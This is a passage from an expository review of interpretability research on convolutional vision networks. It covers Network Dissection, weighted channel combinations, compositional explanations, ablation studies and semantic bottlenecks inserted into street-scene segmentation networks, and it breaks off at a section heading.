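# Measuring the interpretability of internal representations in vision networks, and the effect of semantic bottlenecks

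## Channels, concepts and segmentation: the background

A vision network takes an image and outputs a prediction, such as a label for the whole image or for every pixel. It computes many layers of intermediate numbers along the way. These numbers result from training on examples rather than design by hand, and most of them do not stand for anything a person could name. Since 2017, researchers have scored how well parts of a network match visual concepts that people have marked in images, such as wheel, glass, sky and brick. Some have also tried to raise the scores by inserting a semantic bottleneck, a narrow layer whose few outputs should each match one concept.

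### From image to activation maps

A digital colour image is a three-dimensional block of numbers: height, width, and three values per pixel for red, green and blue. Teaching material such as the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 15* (2025) calls that third dimension the channels. A convolutional network keeps the format and changes what the channels hold. Its first layer slides a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across the image. At each position the layer multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products, so the sum comes out large where that patch of the image resembles the pattern in the weights. One filter, slid over the whole picture, gives one grid of numbers. That grid is an activation map, and the output of the layer is a stack of such maps, one per channel. (Much of the literature says "unit", "filter" or "neuron"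 where "channel" would do.)

The next layer repeats the operation on the stack of maps instead of the pixels. Each of its filters takes in all the channels below at once, so later layers can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. The maps also tend to get coarser in later layers. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes a network whose last maps have one-eighth of the image's height and width, so a street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels produces maps of 256 by 128 locations. To look at such a map, one enlarges it to the size of the photograph and lays it on top.

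D2L's current textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* still describes these networks as a cornerstone of computer vision, alongside vision transformers.

### One wheel, one channel or many

Suppose a photograph shows a parked car and a bicycle, and one channel in some layer of a network has high values at the four patches where the wheels are and values near zero everywhere else. Anyone who lays the channel's activation map over the photograph can see that it responds to wheels. Networks can learn channels like this without being trained to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to classify objects in which unit 246 detects bicycle wheels. *Zoom In*, an essay on tracing individual neurons in a vision network, describes a car detector that the network builds from wheel and window detectors.

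Another layer may have no such channel. For the same photograph, one of its maps is high on the wheels, but also on a traffic light and a manhole cover. Another is high on anything dark near the road, and a third responds to wheels only when they face the camera side-on. No single map shows the wheels, but a later layer can still detect them, because a weighted sum of many maps may be high at the wheels and low elsewhere. This is a distributed representation, in which many channels together represent each concept and each channel helps represent many concepts. The opposite is a local code, with one channel for each concept.

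Real networks seem to lie somewhere between the two, and Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tried to measure where. They argued that at least some concepts must share channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are things to tell apart in a complex scene. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the older image classifier that they mainly studied, has 256 channels, while their test images carry labels for 1,197 concepts. For each concept that had pixel labels, they learned a set of weights over all the channels of a layer so that the weighted sum marks the concept's pixels, and compared the result with the single best channel. The weighted sum did at least as well for 91.6% of the concepts in AlexNet's first layer and for 75.7% in the last convolutional layer. They also found that one channel can serve several concepts, such as a channel in that last layer that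 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, describe representations as distributed across hundreds of channels. That is a fair description of a whole layer, but it may slightly overstate how many channels a single concept needs. When Fong and Vedaldi varied the number of channels they allowed, segmentation of object parts, such as wheels, was best with about 8. Objects needed 16, and only colours needed as many as 128. The figure of 8 is uncertain because Fong and Vedaldi attribute the decline for parts at higher numbers to unstable training. Even with only eight channels, a person would have to identify them and then read their maps together, and each channel also responds to other concepts.

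### Segmentation and the two meanings of mIoU

The main bottleneck experiments concern semantic segmentation. *Segmentation Transformer* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines this task as assigning one of a fixed number of class labels to each pixel of an image. In the street photograph, every pixel of the car, including the tyres, should get the label "car", and every pixel of the wall should get "building" or "wall". The task suits the study of channels because the network's prediction, the human annotation and the activation map are all grids over the same image, so any two can be compared by laying one over the other and counting the pixels where they overlap.

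The usual measure of segmentation quality is intersection over union, or IoU. Suppose a car covers 20 pixels of a 10 by 10 picture, and the network labels 20 pixels as car and gets 15 of them right. The two areas share 15 pixels and together cover 25, so the IoU is 15/25, or 0.6. Plain accuracy would be 0.9, because only 10 of the 100 pixels are wrong, and most of the correct ones are easy background. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, write IoU as TP/(TP+FP+FN). In the example, TP is the 15 car pixels that the network labels correctly, FP is the 5 pixels it wrongly calls car, and FN is the 5 car pixels it misses. Cordts and colleagues add up these counts over the whole test set before dividing.

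The task score, segmentation mIoU (mean IoU), is the IoU averaged over all classes. Bicycles therefore count as much as road, although they cover far less of the image. Within a class, large objects still affect the score more than small ones, as Cordts and colleagues point out, because a car close to the camera contributes many more pixels than one at the end of the street.

Losch and colleagues also write "mIoU" for something else, namely how well one channel matches one concept. Here they pick a threshold and treat every location where the channel exceeds it as "on". This turns the activation map into a mask $M$, which they compare with the mask $L$ of the pixels that people have marked as, say, wheel. Ordinary IoU is harsh on small things. In their example a concept covers two pixels, and the channel hits one of them and wrongly adds one more. The union is three pixels and the IoU is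 1/3, after what is really a slip of one pixel. So they take the mean of two IoUs, one for the concept and one for everything else, where a bar means "all the other pixels":

$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|} + \frac{|\bar{M} \cap \bar{L}|}{|\bar{M} \cup \bar{L}|}\right)$$

This is the alignment mIoU. As with the task score, the sums run over the whole dataset before the division.

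This change affects how the scores should be read. If the two-pixel wheel is in a 100-pixel picture, the channel and annotation agree on 97 background pixels out of a union of 99, so the second term is 0.98 and the channel's score rises from 0.33 to 0.66. A channel that never activates gets 0 for the first term and 98/100 for the second, so it scores 0.49. For a small concept, then, a channel can reach an alignment mIoU of about one half without detecting anything. In segmentation, a baseline that ignores the image scores much lower. Cordts and colleagues gave every test image the same fixed label map, built from the most frequent class at each position, and got an mIoU of about 10%.

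### The street scenes, the concept labels and the two networks

The dataset for the task is Cityscapes, which Cordts and colleagues recorded from behind a windshield in 50 cities, most of them German, while avoiding heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined everything in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image. These are split into 2,975 training images and 500 validation images with public labels, and 1,525 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. The benchmark scores 19 classes. Cityscapes has a class for cars but none for wheels, windows or glass, so testing whether a channel stands for wheels requires labels from another source.

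Bau and colleagues built such a source, called Broden, by merging five existing image collections and adding automatic colour names. Its 1,197 concepts range from colours, textures and materials to parts, objects and whole scenes. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". They warn that a channel that matches a sensible concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Broden is also a poor match for the present purpose because most of its images do not show streets.

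Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) made Broden+, a tidied version of Broden, in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* because they wanted to train segmentation networks on Broden and found its classes too unbalanced. They merged near-duplicates (stone and concrete became stone), dropped rare labels and were left with 57,095 images. They count 152 kinds of part. Losch and colleagues count 351 in the same collection, apparently because they treat a car's wheel and a bus's wheel as separate concepts. Their list for street scenes includes "wheel" six times, under car, van, truck, bus, bike and motorbike.

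The experiments insert bottlenecks into two networks. The older one is PSPNet, the network of Zhao and colleagues with the coarse maps. Its distinctive module averages those maps over the whole image and over grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 cells, then attaches the averages to the original maps. This gives the final layer some information about the surroundings. A baseline network without the module labelled a boat on a river as a car. PSPNet reached 80.2% on Cityscapes, the best result at the time.

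MS-OCRNet combines two later ideas. The first, from Yuan and colleagues, is to describe each pixel partly by the object it belongs to. The network makes a rough segmentation, summarises each region, and mixes the summaries into the description of every pixel. *Hierarchical Multi-Scale Attention for Semantic Segmentation* (Tao, Sapra and Catanzaro, 2020) adds the second idea, which is to run the network on the image at several sizes and learn how much each size should count for each pixel. Thin posts are segmented better in an enlarged image, and broad stretches of road in a reduced one. The full system in that paper, trained with extra images, reached 85.1% on the Cityscapes test set. Losch and colleagues trained their own copies of PSPNet and MS-OCRNet on only the finely labelled Cityscapes images. PSPNet scored 77.6% on the validation images and MS-OCRNet 79.6%, which are the scores a network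 with a bottleneck has to match.

In these copies, both networks use the same trunk, a 101-layer design called ResNet-101. It produces 512 maps after its third stage, 1,024 after the fourth and 2,048 after the fifth. PSPNet's averaging module increases the number to 4,096. Someone inspecting that layer has about 134 million numbers to examine for one full-size street photograph.

### Inspectability and interpretability

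Bau and colleagues use "interpretability" for the match between single channels and single concepts. Losch and colleagues call that match "inspectability" in their 2021 paper, and describe it more modestly as "a way towards achieving true interpretability". The narrower word is better, because interpreting a network also requires knowing how it uses its channels. A person can see that a channel matches wheels perfectly and still not know whether the later layers use it to predict "car", don't use it at all, or use small variations in its values that have nothing to do with wheels.

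Fong and Vedaldi treat the learned weights for a concept as a point in space and look at which concepts lie close together. In AlexNet, the nearest neighbours of "wheel" are "bicycle" and "motorbike". We can therefore understand something about how the layer organises what it encodes, even if none of its channels is readable on its own.

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates passive methods, which explain a trained network without changing it, from active ones, which make interpretability part of the design. Network Dissection is passive, since it runs labelled images through a trained network and reports which channels match labelled concepts. Semantic bottlenecks are mostly active, but they can be added to a network that already works. *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019) inserts the new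 layer into such a network and retrains only the layers after it. The layers before the bottleneck remain as hard to interpret as they were, but the design guarantees that everything after it depends only on the bottleneck's channels.

Wan and colleagues list the lack of agreed measures among the field's standing problems. In 2021 Losch and colleagues proposed a measure, the AUiC, which scores how well a layer's channels match a set of labelled concepts on a scale from 0 to 1. Their bottlenecks mostly score higher than the ordinary layers of the same networks. The higher scores could mean that a person can now follow how the network gets from a street photograph to the label "car". They could also mean much less, for instance that a layer trained to match a list of labels does so.

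## 2017 to 2020: counting channels that match a labelled concept

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) measures the interpretability of a layer by counting the concepts in the Broden dataset that at least one of its channels segments reasonably well. To do this, it treats every channel as a crude segmentation network for every concept.

### How the method labels a channel

The first step is to run all the Broden images through the network and record one channel's activation maps. Pooling the values from all images and locations gives a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. Each channel gets its own threshold because channels differ in scale. The method then enlarges each map to the size of the annotation, filling in values between the original grid points, and marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels form the mask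 $M_k$. For each concept $c$ with annotated mask $L_c$, the score is the plain IoU, summed over the dataset before the division:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Broden merges several collections, and some of its images have no part labels. The sums for "wheel" leave those images out, because they can't be used to check whether a channel missed a wheel. Each channel is named after the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. The layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels detect, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors, so ten wheel detectors add only one to the score.

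A made-up collection of 1,000 fully labelled images, each 100 by 100 pixels, contains 10 million pixels. A channel's mask covers 0.5% of them, or 50,000 pixels, and overlaps three concepts as follows.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Shared with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 30,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 0.14 |
| Bicycle | 200,000 | 20,000 | 230,000 | 0.09 |
| Black | 1,500,000 | 40,000 | 1,510,000 | 0.03 |

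The channel counts as a wheel detector, although four-fifths of its mask lies on black pixels and a fifth on wheels. It could not have been labelled "black", because even if the whole mask lay on black pixels, the IoU would be 50,000/1,500,000, or 0.033. In general, a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with any concept that covers more than 12.5% of them.

The tight threshold therefore pushes labels towards small and specific things. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) defend this as intended. They found that looser thresholds assign more channels to colours, textures and other generic concepts. For example, one channel responds most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold both are labelled "brown". Each channel's two labels are accurate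 at different levels of activation. Losch and colleagues later designed the AUiC partly to avoid depending on such fixed thresholds.

The other cut-off, 0.04, is lenient. A mask and a concept of the same size reach it by sharing about 8% of their pixels. That is about 15 times what chance would give for a concept that covers 0.5% of the images, so the match is real, but most of the mask still lies outside the concept. Freiesleben (2023) calls the cut-off surprisingly low in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosopher's critique of the idea that single channels stand for concepts. He points out that even the best examples in the original paper only reach an IoU of about 0.3, and that up to 37 channels in one network share the label "airplane". Bau and colleagues had already found that other cut-offs change how many channels count as detectors but leave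 the ranking of networks stable. This supports using the count to compare networks, but not reading each label as a full description of its channel.

A channel with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel in a scene classifier with an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes. Applying a simple cut-off to its highest activation in each image separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The channel therefore indicates fairly well whether an airplane is present, but outlines it poorly. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) later ran sanity checks on scores of this kind.

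### The rotation test

A count of detectors is only interesting if channels match concepts more often than other directions in a layer's activation space do. With 1,197 concepts to choose from, perhaps any direction would match one. Earlier work had suggested this, reporting that random weighted sums of channels looked just as meaningful as the channels themselves.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a copy trained to classify scenes. They drew a random rotation $Q$, a 256 by 256 matrix that turns the space of activations without stretching it, and replaced the layer's output $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$. Each new channel is a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation loses nothing, since multiplying by the transpose $Q^T$ undoes it. If $g$ stands for all the later layers, one can define $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$, and then

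$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

for every image. The rotated network gives exactly the same outputs as the original, and so has exactly the same accuracy.

Suppose channel $w$ is high on wheels and channel $g$ is high on glass. Rotating them by 45 degrees produces $(w-g)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(w+g)/\sqrt{2}$. The first still picks out wheels, because glass makes it negative, but the second is high on both wheels and glass, so it no longer matches a single label. With 256 channels, each mixture contains positive contributions from many unrelated channels, so few mixtures still match one label.

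The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on scenes and ten times on one trained on objects, and the count dropped in both. They also tested whether a rotated layer is harder to learn from. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the top layers from scratch. The classifier reached 51.9% with the original channels and 51.7% with rotated ones.

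So two networks can compute the same function and differ fivefold in how many concepts one can read off their channels. Accuracy can't distinguish them, so readability has to be measured separately. The test also shows that, after training, single channels usually match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do. A carefully chosen mixture could still match a concept better than any single channel, so the test doesn't show that the channel axes are the best ones available.

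### Which networks and layers score higher

Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several designs and found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. (Losch and colleagues' street-scene networks also have a ResNet trunk, so their bottlenecks are compared with a kind of layer that already scores well.) Size partly explains the ranking. ResNet's last layer has 2,048 channels and AlexNet's has 256, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of channels, VGG came first.

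Width also matters within a single design. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and simplifying the layers after it produced many more unique detectors, but lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts. Either the design can't separate more concepts, or separating more would not help it classify scenes.

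Within a network, early layers mostly match colours and textures, and later layers match objects and parts. People's descriptions of AlexNet's channels show the same shift. Of the 57 channels in the first layer that people could describe consistently, 36 were described by colour and 2 by object. In the last convolutional layer, 114 of 194 were described by object and 12 by colour.

The training task has a large effect on how many detectors a network develops and which concepts they match. Networks trained to recognise scenes have more detectors than the same designs trained to recognise objects, probably because recognising a kitchen or a street involves finding several objects. Networks trained without human labels, for instance on jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, develop many texture detectors and few object detectors. One trained to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors,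 since its input contained no colour. These results suggest that networks develop channels for concepts that help with the task. A network trained on street scenes should therefore be more likely to have channels for wheels and windows, which help to identify cars, than for distinctions that no class depends on.

Higher accuracy doesn't always come with more detectors. Batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes it easy for the network to rotate its channels during training. But networks with more object detectors tended to do better when they reused the networks' last layer for a new task, recognising human actions in photographs. The rotation shows that readability can change without affecting performance, but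 the two are often correlated in networks that people actually train.

### Concepts without a channel, and channels without a concept

Many channels fail the test, and many concepts never get a detector. Network Dissection can't tell whether the layer lacks the concept or encodes it in several channels at once. The weighted sums of Net2Vec, the method of Fong and Vedaldi, address this. If $w_k$ is the learned weight of channel $k$, and $\mathbb{I}(A_k > T_k)$ is 1 where that channel exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, the predicted mask for a concept is

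$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{I}(A_k(x) > T_k)\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the method marks a pixel when that value exceeds one half, which happens when the sum is positive. Channels can identify wheels together even if none of them responds only to wheels. Suppose the weights for "wheel" are 2 for a channel that responds to round things, 1 for one that responds to dark things near the road, and −2.5 for one that responds to traffic lights. On a wheel, the first two channels are on, so the sum is 3 and the pixel is marked. On a traffic light, the first and third are on, so the sum is −0.5 and the pixel is not marked.

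Weighted sums improved results even for simple concepts, with improvements of up to four times for colours. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the best single channel still did better for a quarter of the concepts. The learned combination could have matched it by putting all the weight on that channel, so these cases reflect failures of learning rather than an advantage of single channels. Fong and Vedaldi traced the failures to concepts with very few example images, where the weights overfit, and to objects that cover less than 1% of the picture.

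They also found that combining channels helped networks trained without human labels more than ordinary classifiers, with gains of about five to six times compared with two to four times. Evidently, these networks do represent some of the concepts that Network Dissection misses, but spread them over several channels. Concepts also share channels. About 15% of the first-layer channels were the best single channel for at least 20 concepts, while many channels in the later layers were not the best for any.

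For concepts such as "dog" and "train", the best single channel had an IoU of zero on many images containing the concept, often because none of its activations there passed the 0.5% threshold. The dataset-wide IoU hides these misses because it sums intersections and unions over all images before dividing. A person who looks only at a channel's strongest responses may think it detects dogs reliably when it misses many of them.

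Net2Vec learns its weights from concept labels, so a combination of channels that detects wheels well shows only that the layer contains enough information to find them. The later layers may never combine the channels in that way.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) still describe one channel at a time, but they use a logical formula that joins concepts by AND, OR and NOT. They score each formula by its IoU with the channel's mask. Because there are far too many formulas to try them all, they use beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas so far, extends each by one concept, and again keeps the best ten. When formulas are limited to one concept, the method is the same as Network Dissection.

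In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on scenes, Network Dissection labels channel 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and a formula with ten raises it to 0.17. The longer formula includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excludes football fields and railings. The channel evidently responds to sports grounds in general, so the label "bullring" is misleading.

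Over all 512 channels, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, an increase of 68%. Some increase was certain, since allowing longer formulas can't lower the best available score. Even with up to ten concepts, a formula and its channel share on average only a tenth of the area they jointly cover. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels and judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. In 28 of the 88, the concepts seem unrelated as words but share a visual pattern. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

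La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, later extended the formulas beyond a channel's highest activations to other ranges of its values. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search, which can miss the best formula, with a search that always finds it.

### Does the network depend on the channels that match?

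None of these scores measures whether later layers use a channel. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means setting the channel to zero everywhere and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for channels that prefer one class. They measured the preference with a selectivity index,

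$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the channel's mean activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its mean on all the others. A channel that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on everything else scores 4/8, or 0.5. If selective channels did most of the work, removing them should hurt most. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective channels did less harm, although nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective channels may be misleading.

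They noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features. A channel that detects wheels perfectly responds to cars, buses and bicycles alike, so it may have only modest class selectivity even though it matches the concept "wheel" very well.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a channel's importance. They removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes the average by only 0.06 points, so the overall figure could not have revealed it. For more than half of the channels in the same layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on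 some class by over 10 points.

Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes will always turn up some large drops by chance. In their reply, Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random directions, using the same kind of rotation as Network Dissection. Removing a single channel hurt particular classes more than removing a random direction did. How well a channel matched a concept also predicted the damage to its worst-hit class, though less strongly than class selectivity did. They attribute the weaker link to concept channels contributing to many classes at once, as one would expect of a wheel detector.

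In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of channels from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG scene classifier. They measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, a test on which guessing gives 50%. Removing the four most important channels lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts.

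The four channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels came from a 1% threshold and from concept masks produced by a segmentation network instead of Broden's annotators. The channels were chosen by how much damage removing them caused, and their labels were looked up afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that channels the network needs for ski resorts match sensible concepts, but not that a channel with a high IoU for snow must be important. However, channels that were among the four most important for many classes also tended to match concepts better.

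In one experiment in the same paper, the authors did select channels by their match, using a network that generates pictures of churches from random numbers. They ranked one layer's channels by their IoU with the trees in the output and switched off the top 20. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 generated images, while buildings stayed in place and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. This is the clearest case of a concept score predicting what a channel does. However, nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other channels must also produce trees, and the experiment tested a generator rather than a network that recognises or segments images.

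Freiesleben proposes that a channel represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing it takes away the concept's role in the prediction. He finds the evidence for the second condition weak, because removing one channel lowers accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average, and he expects that removing all 37 airplane channels would do little harm. That expectation looks doubtful, because when several channels carry the same information, the effect of removing one is a poor guide to the effect of removing them all. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten most important channels for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points, while removing random channels had almost no effect. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a similar pattern for groups of channels that prefer faces.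 Silencing a group impaired recognition more for images that activated it more strongly. Freiesleben's first condition is harder for single channels to satisfy, since most match a concept only loosely.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective channels, because it removes channels that the rest of the network has come to depend on. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the channels' average class selectivity. Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of one network by over 2% and reduced selectivity in another by a factor of 2.5 without lowering its accuracy. The selectivity had not simply moved into combinations of channels, as it would under a rotation. Rewarding selectivity, even slightly, lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Selective channels may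 still be useful early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing them does more damage then than later.

This drop in accuracy suggests a risk in training networks to have readable channels. The risk may not apply to channels that match concepts, because a channel for wheels can help identify every class of wheeled vehicle, while a channel devoted to one class is useful for little else.

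## 2018 to 2019: the first semantic bottlenecks

Network Dissection analyzes a trained network without changing it, and shows that many of its channels match no concept well. A semantic bottleneck changes the network so that its later layers receive only inputs people can understand. Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) used English sentences as these inputs in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*. A year later, Losch and colleagues used concept channels in a network that labels street scenes.

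### An image reduced to text

Bucher and colleagues built a system that replaces a photograph with a caption and ten questions and answers. One network writes the caption, a second answers questions about the picture, and a third picks each question based on the previous answers. A last network turns the text into a list of numbers and uses it to predict which of 80 kinds of object the photograph contains.

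Using this text alone, the system reached a mean average precision of 56.0% (a measure of how well it ranks images that contain an object above images that don't). A classifier using ordinary image features reached 61.1%. With captions and answers written by people, the text-based system reached 72.2%. A short text can therefore hold enough information for this task, and the system was limited by the networks that generated the text.

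Bucher and colleagues tested intelligibility by asking whether people could use the text to spot the classifier's mistakes. For 1,000 test images, users saw the photograph and the generated text. For each of the 80 labels, they marked whether the text omitted the object, included it wrongly or was correct about it. The classifier had missed 614 objects and wrongly reported 588. Users caught 308 of the misses (50%) and 213 of the false reports (36%). They were right 81% of the time when they flagged a miss and 44% of the time when they flagged a false report.

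Dropping the labels that users distrusted, about 4% of the total, raised the mean average precision from 54.3% to 84.2%. Dropping the 7% of labels with the lowest classifier confidence raised it only to 66.1%. The comparison is unfair because the users could see the photograph and so knew the right answer. The study actually measures how often a wrong label occurs together with a visible mistake in the text. A fairer comparison with the confidence score is an automatic detector trained to predict failures from the image and the encoded text. Dropping 7% of the labels using this detector raised the precision to 79.8%.

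### Building concept channels into PSPNet

A caption doesn't mark where things are, so it is of little use for labelling pixels. Losch and colleagues wanted a bottleneck that keeps the format of a convolutional layer, with one activation map per concept. They started from a pretrained PSPNet and split it in two at one of its layers.

They first trained the concept detectors. With the earlier part frozen, they ran Broden+ images through it and trained a linear classifier to predict the labelled part or material at each location from the layer's channels. Parts and materials had separate classifiers, because a single pixel can be both "car door" and "metal". If $a$ is the list of activations at one location, the detectors compute

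$$s = Wa + b$$

where each row of $W$ holds the weights for one concept, and $b$ is a list of constants. After PSPNet's pyramid module $a$ has 4,096 numbers, and with 70 concepts $s$ has 70.

They then inserted the detectors into the network so that the later layers received only the detectors' outputs. They resized the first of these layers to accept 70 channels instead of 4,096, and retrained all the later layers on Cityscapes for 10,000 steps, keeping the detectors and the earlier layers frozen. The later layers can't respond to any change in $a$ that leaves $Wa$ the same, and since $W$ has only 70 rows, at least 4,026 of the 4,096 dimensions are lost.

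Losch and colleagues also considered training the whole network from scratch with an extra objective for the concepts, but this requires carefully balancing the objectives. Freezing the detectors also prevents the segmentation task from changing what they compute. However, the later layers can still use any other information in the 70 numbers, a problem that later work calls leakage.

### Choosing the 70 concepts

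Losch and colleagues picked by hand 70 of the 377 parts and materials in Broden+ as relevant to streets. Eleven are materials, such as brick, glass, rubber and skin. The other 59 are parts, including 14 for people, nine for cars, five for buildings and one each for sky (cloud) and road (crosswalk).

They deliberately left out whole objects, such as "car". A "car" channel in the bottleneck would already do the segmentation network's job, so a person who asked why the network had labelled some pixels "car" would learn only that the channel was on. Lower-level concepts, such as wheels and windshields, could help explain the label.

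The exclusion is only partly successful, because the list has a separate wheel for each kind of vehicle, and a detector has to distinguish cars from buses to some extent to distinguish their wheels. Other classes have no parts of their own among the 59. The later layers have to recognise traffic signs, for example, from materials and from parts of other things.

### What the bottleneck costs

The pretrained PSPNet scored 78.5% segmentation mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images. The 77.6% given earlier is for the copy the same group trained for its 2021 paper. Losch and colleagues tried the 70 concepts at six places in the network.

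| Bottleneck placed after | Channels it replaces | Segmentation mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| No bottleneck, 10,000 more steps | – | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Block 1 | 128 | 74.4% | 95.5% |
| Block 2 | 256 | 74.7% | 95.5% |
| Block 3 | 512 | 73.1% | 95.1% |
| Block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Pyramid module | 4,096 | 72.8% | 94.7% |
| Penultimate layer | 512 | 65.1% | 94.3% |

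The second row is the fairer baseline. Ordinary further training lowered mIoU by 2.3 points and slightly raised pixel accuracy. Losch and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which counts every pixel equally and so favours large classes, while mIoU weights every class equally. Compared with this baseline, the bottleneck after block 4 does not lower mIoU, although it reduces 1,024 channels to 70. The bottleneck after the pyramid module lowers mIoU by 3.4 points, and the one at the penultimate layer lowers it by 11.1.

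The penultimate layer probably does badly because only the final layer is left to turn 70 channels into 19 classes. After block 4, the network still has its fifth block, the pyramid module and the classifier. These layers help the score, but a person who has read the 70 channels still has to understand them too. Marcos et al. (2020) made this objection to the 2019 design in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, writing that the highly non-linear layers after the bottleneck make its relation to the output difficult to study.

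Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019), in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, used a simpler connection between attributes and output in a network that rates how scenic a British landscape photograph is. The network computes 33 attribute maps, for things like trees, clouds and ocean, and the rating is a weighted sum of their values, so anyone can read off how much the ocean in a photograph added to its rating. When they trained the attribute maps first and then froze them, as Losch and colleagues did, the error was 25% higher than that of an unrestricted network. Training the maps on attributes and ratings together cut this gap to 2.3%. It also raised the average precision of the attribute predictions from 0.33 to 0.42, so adding the rating task didn't harm the maps, at least on the attribute dataset.

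Losch and colleagues also varied the number of concepts, this time always placing the bottleneck after the pyramid module. With all 377 concepts the mIoU was 76.4%, slightly above the fairer baseline. It fell to 76.0% with 162 concepts, 72.8% with 70, 65.1% with 36 and 26.0% with six. They found it encouraging that performance approaches the baseline quickly as concepts are added. But the set of 162 still included concepts related to animals, which they removed to get down to 70, and Cityscapes has no animal class. If parts of animals help to label streets, the later layers must be using something in those channels other than the presence of animals.

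### Relevant and irrelevant concepts

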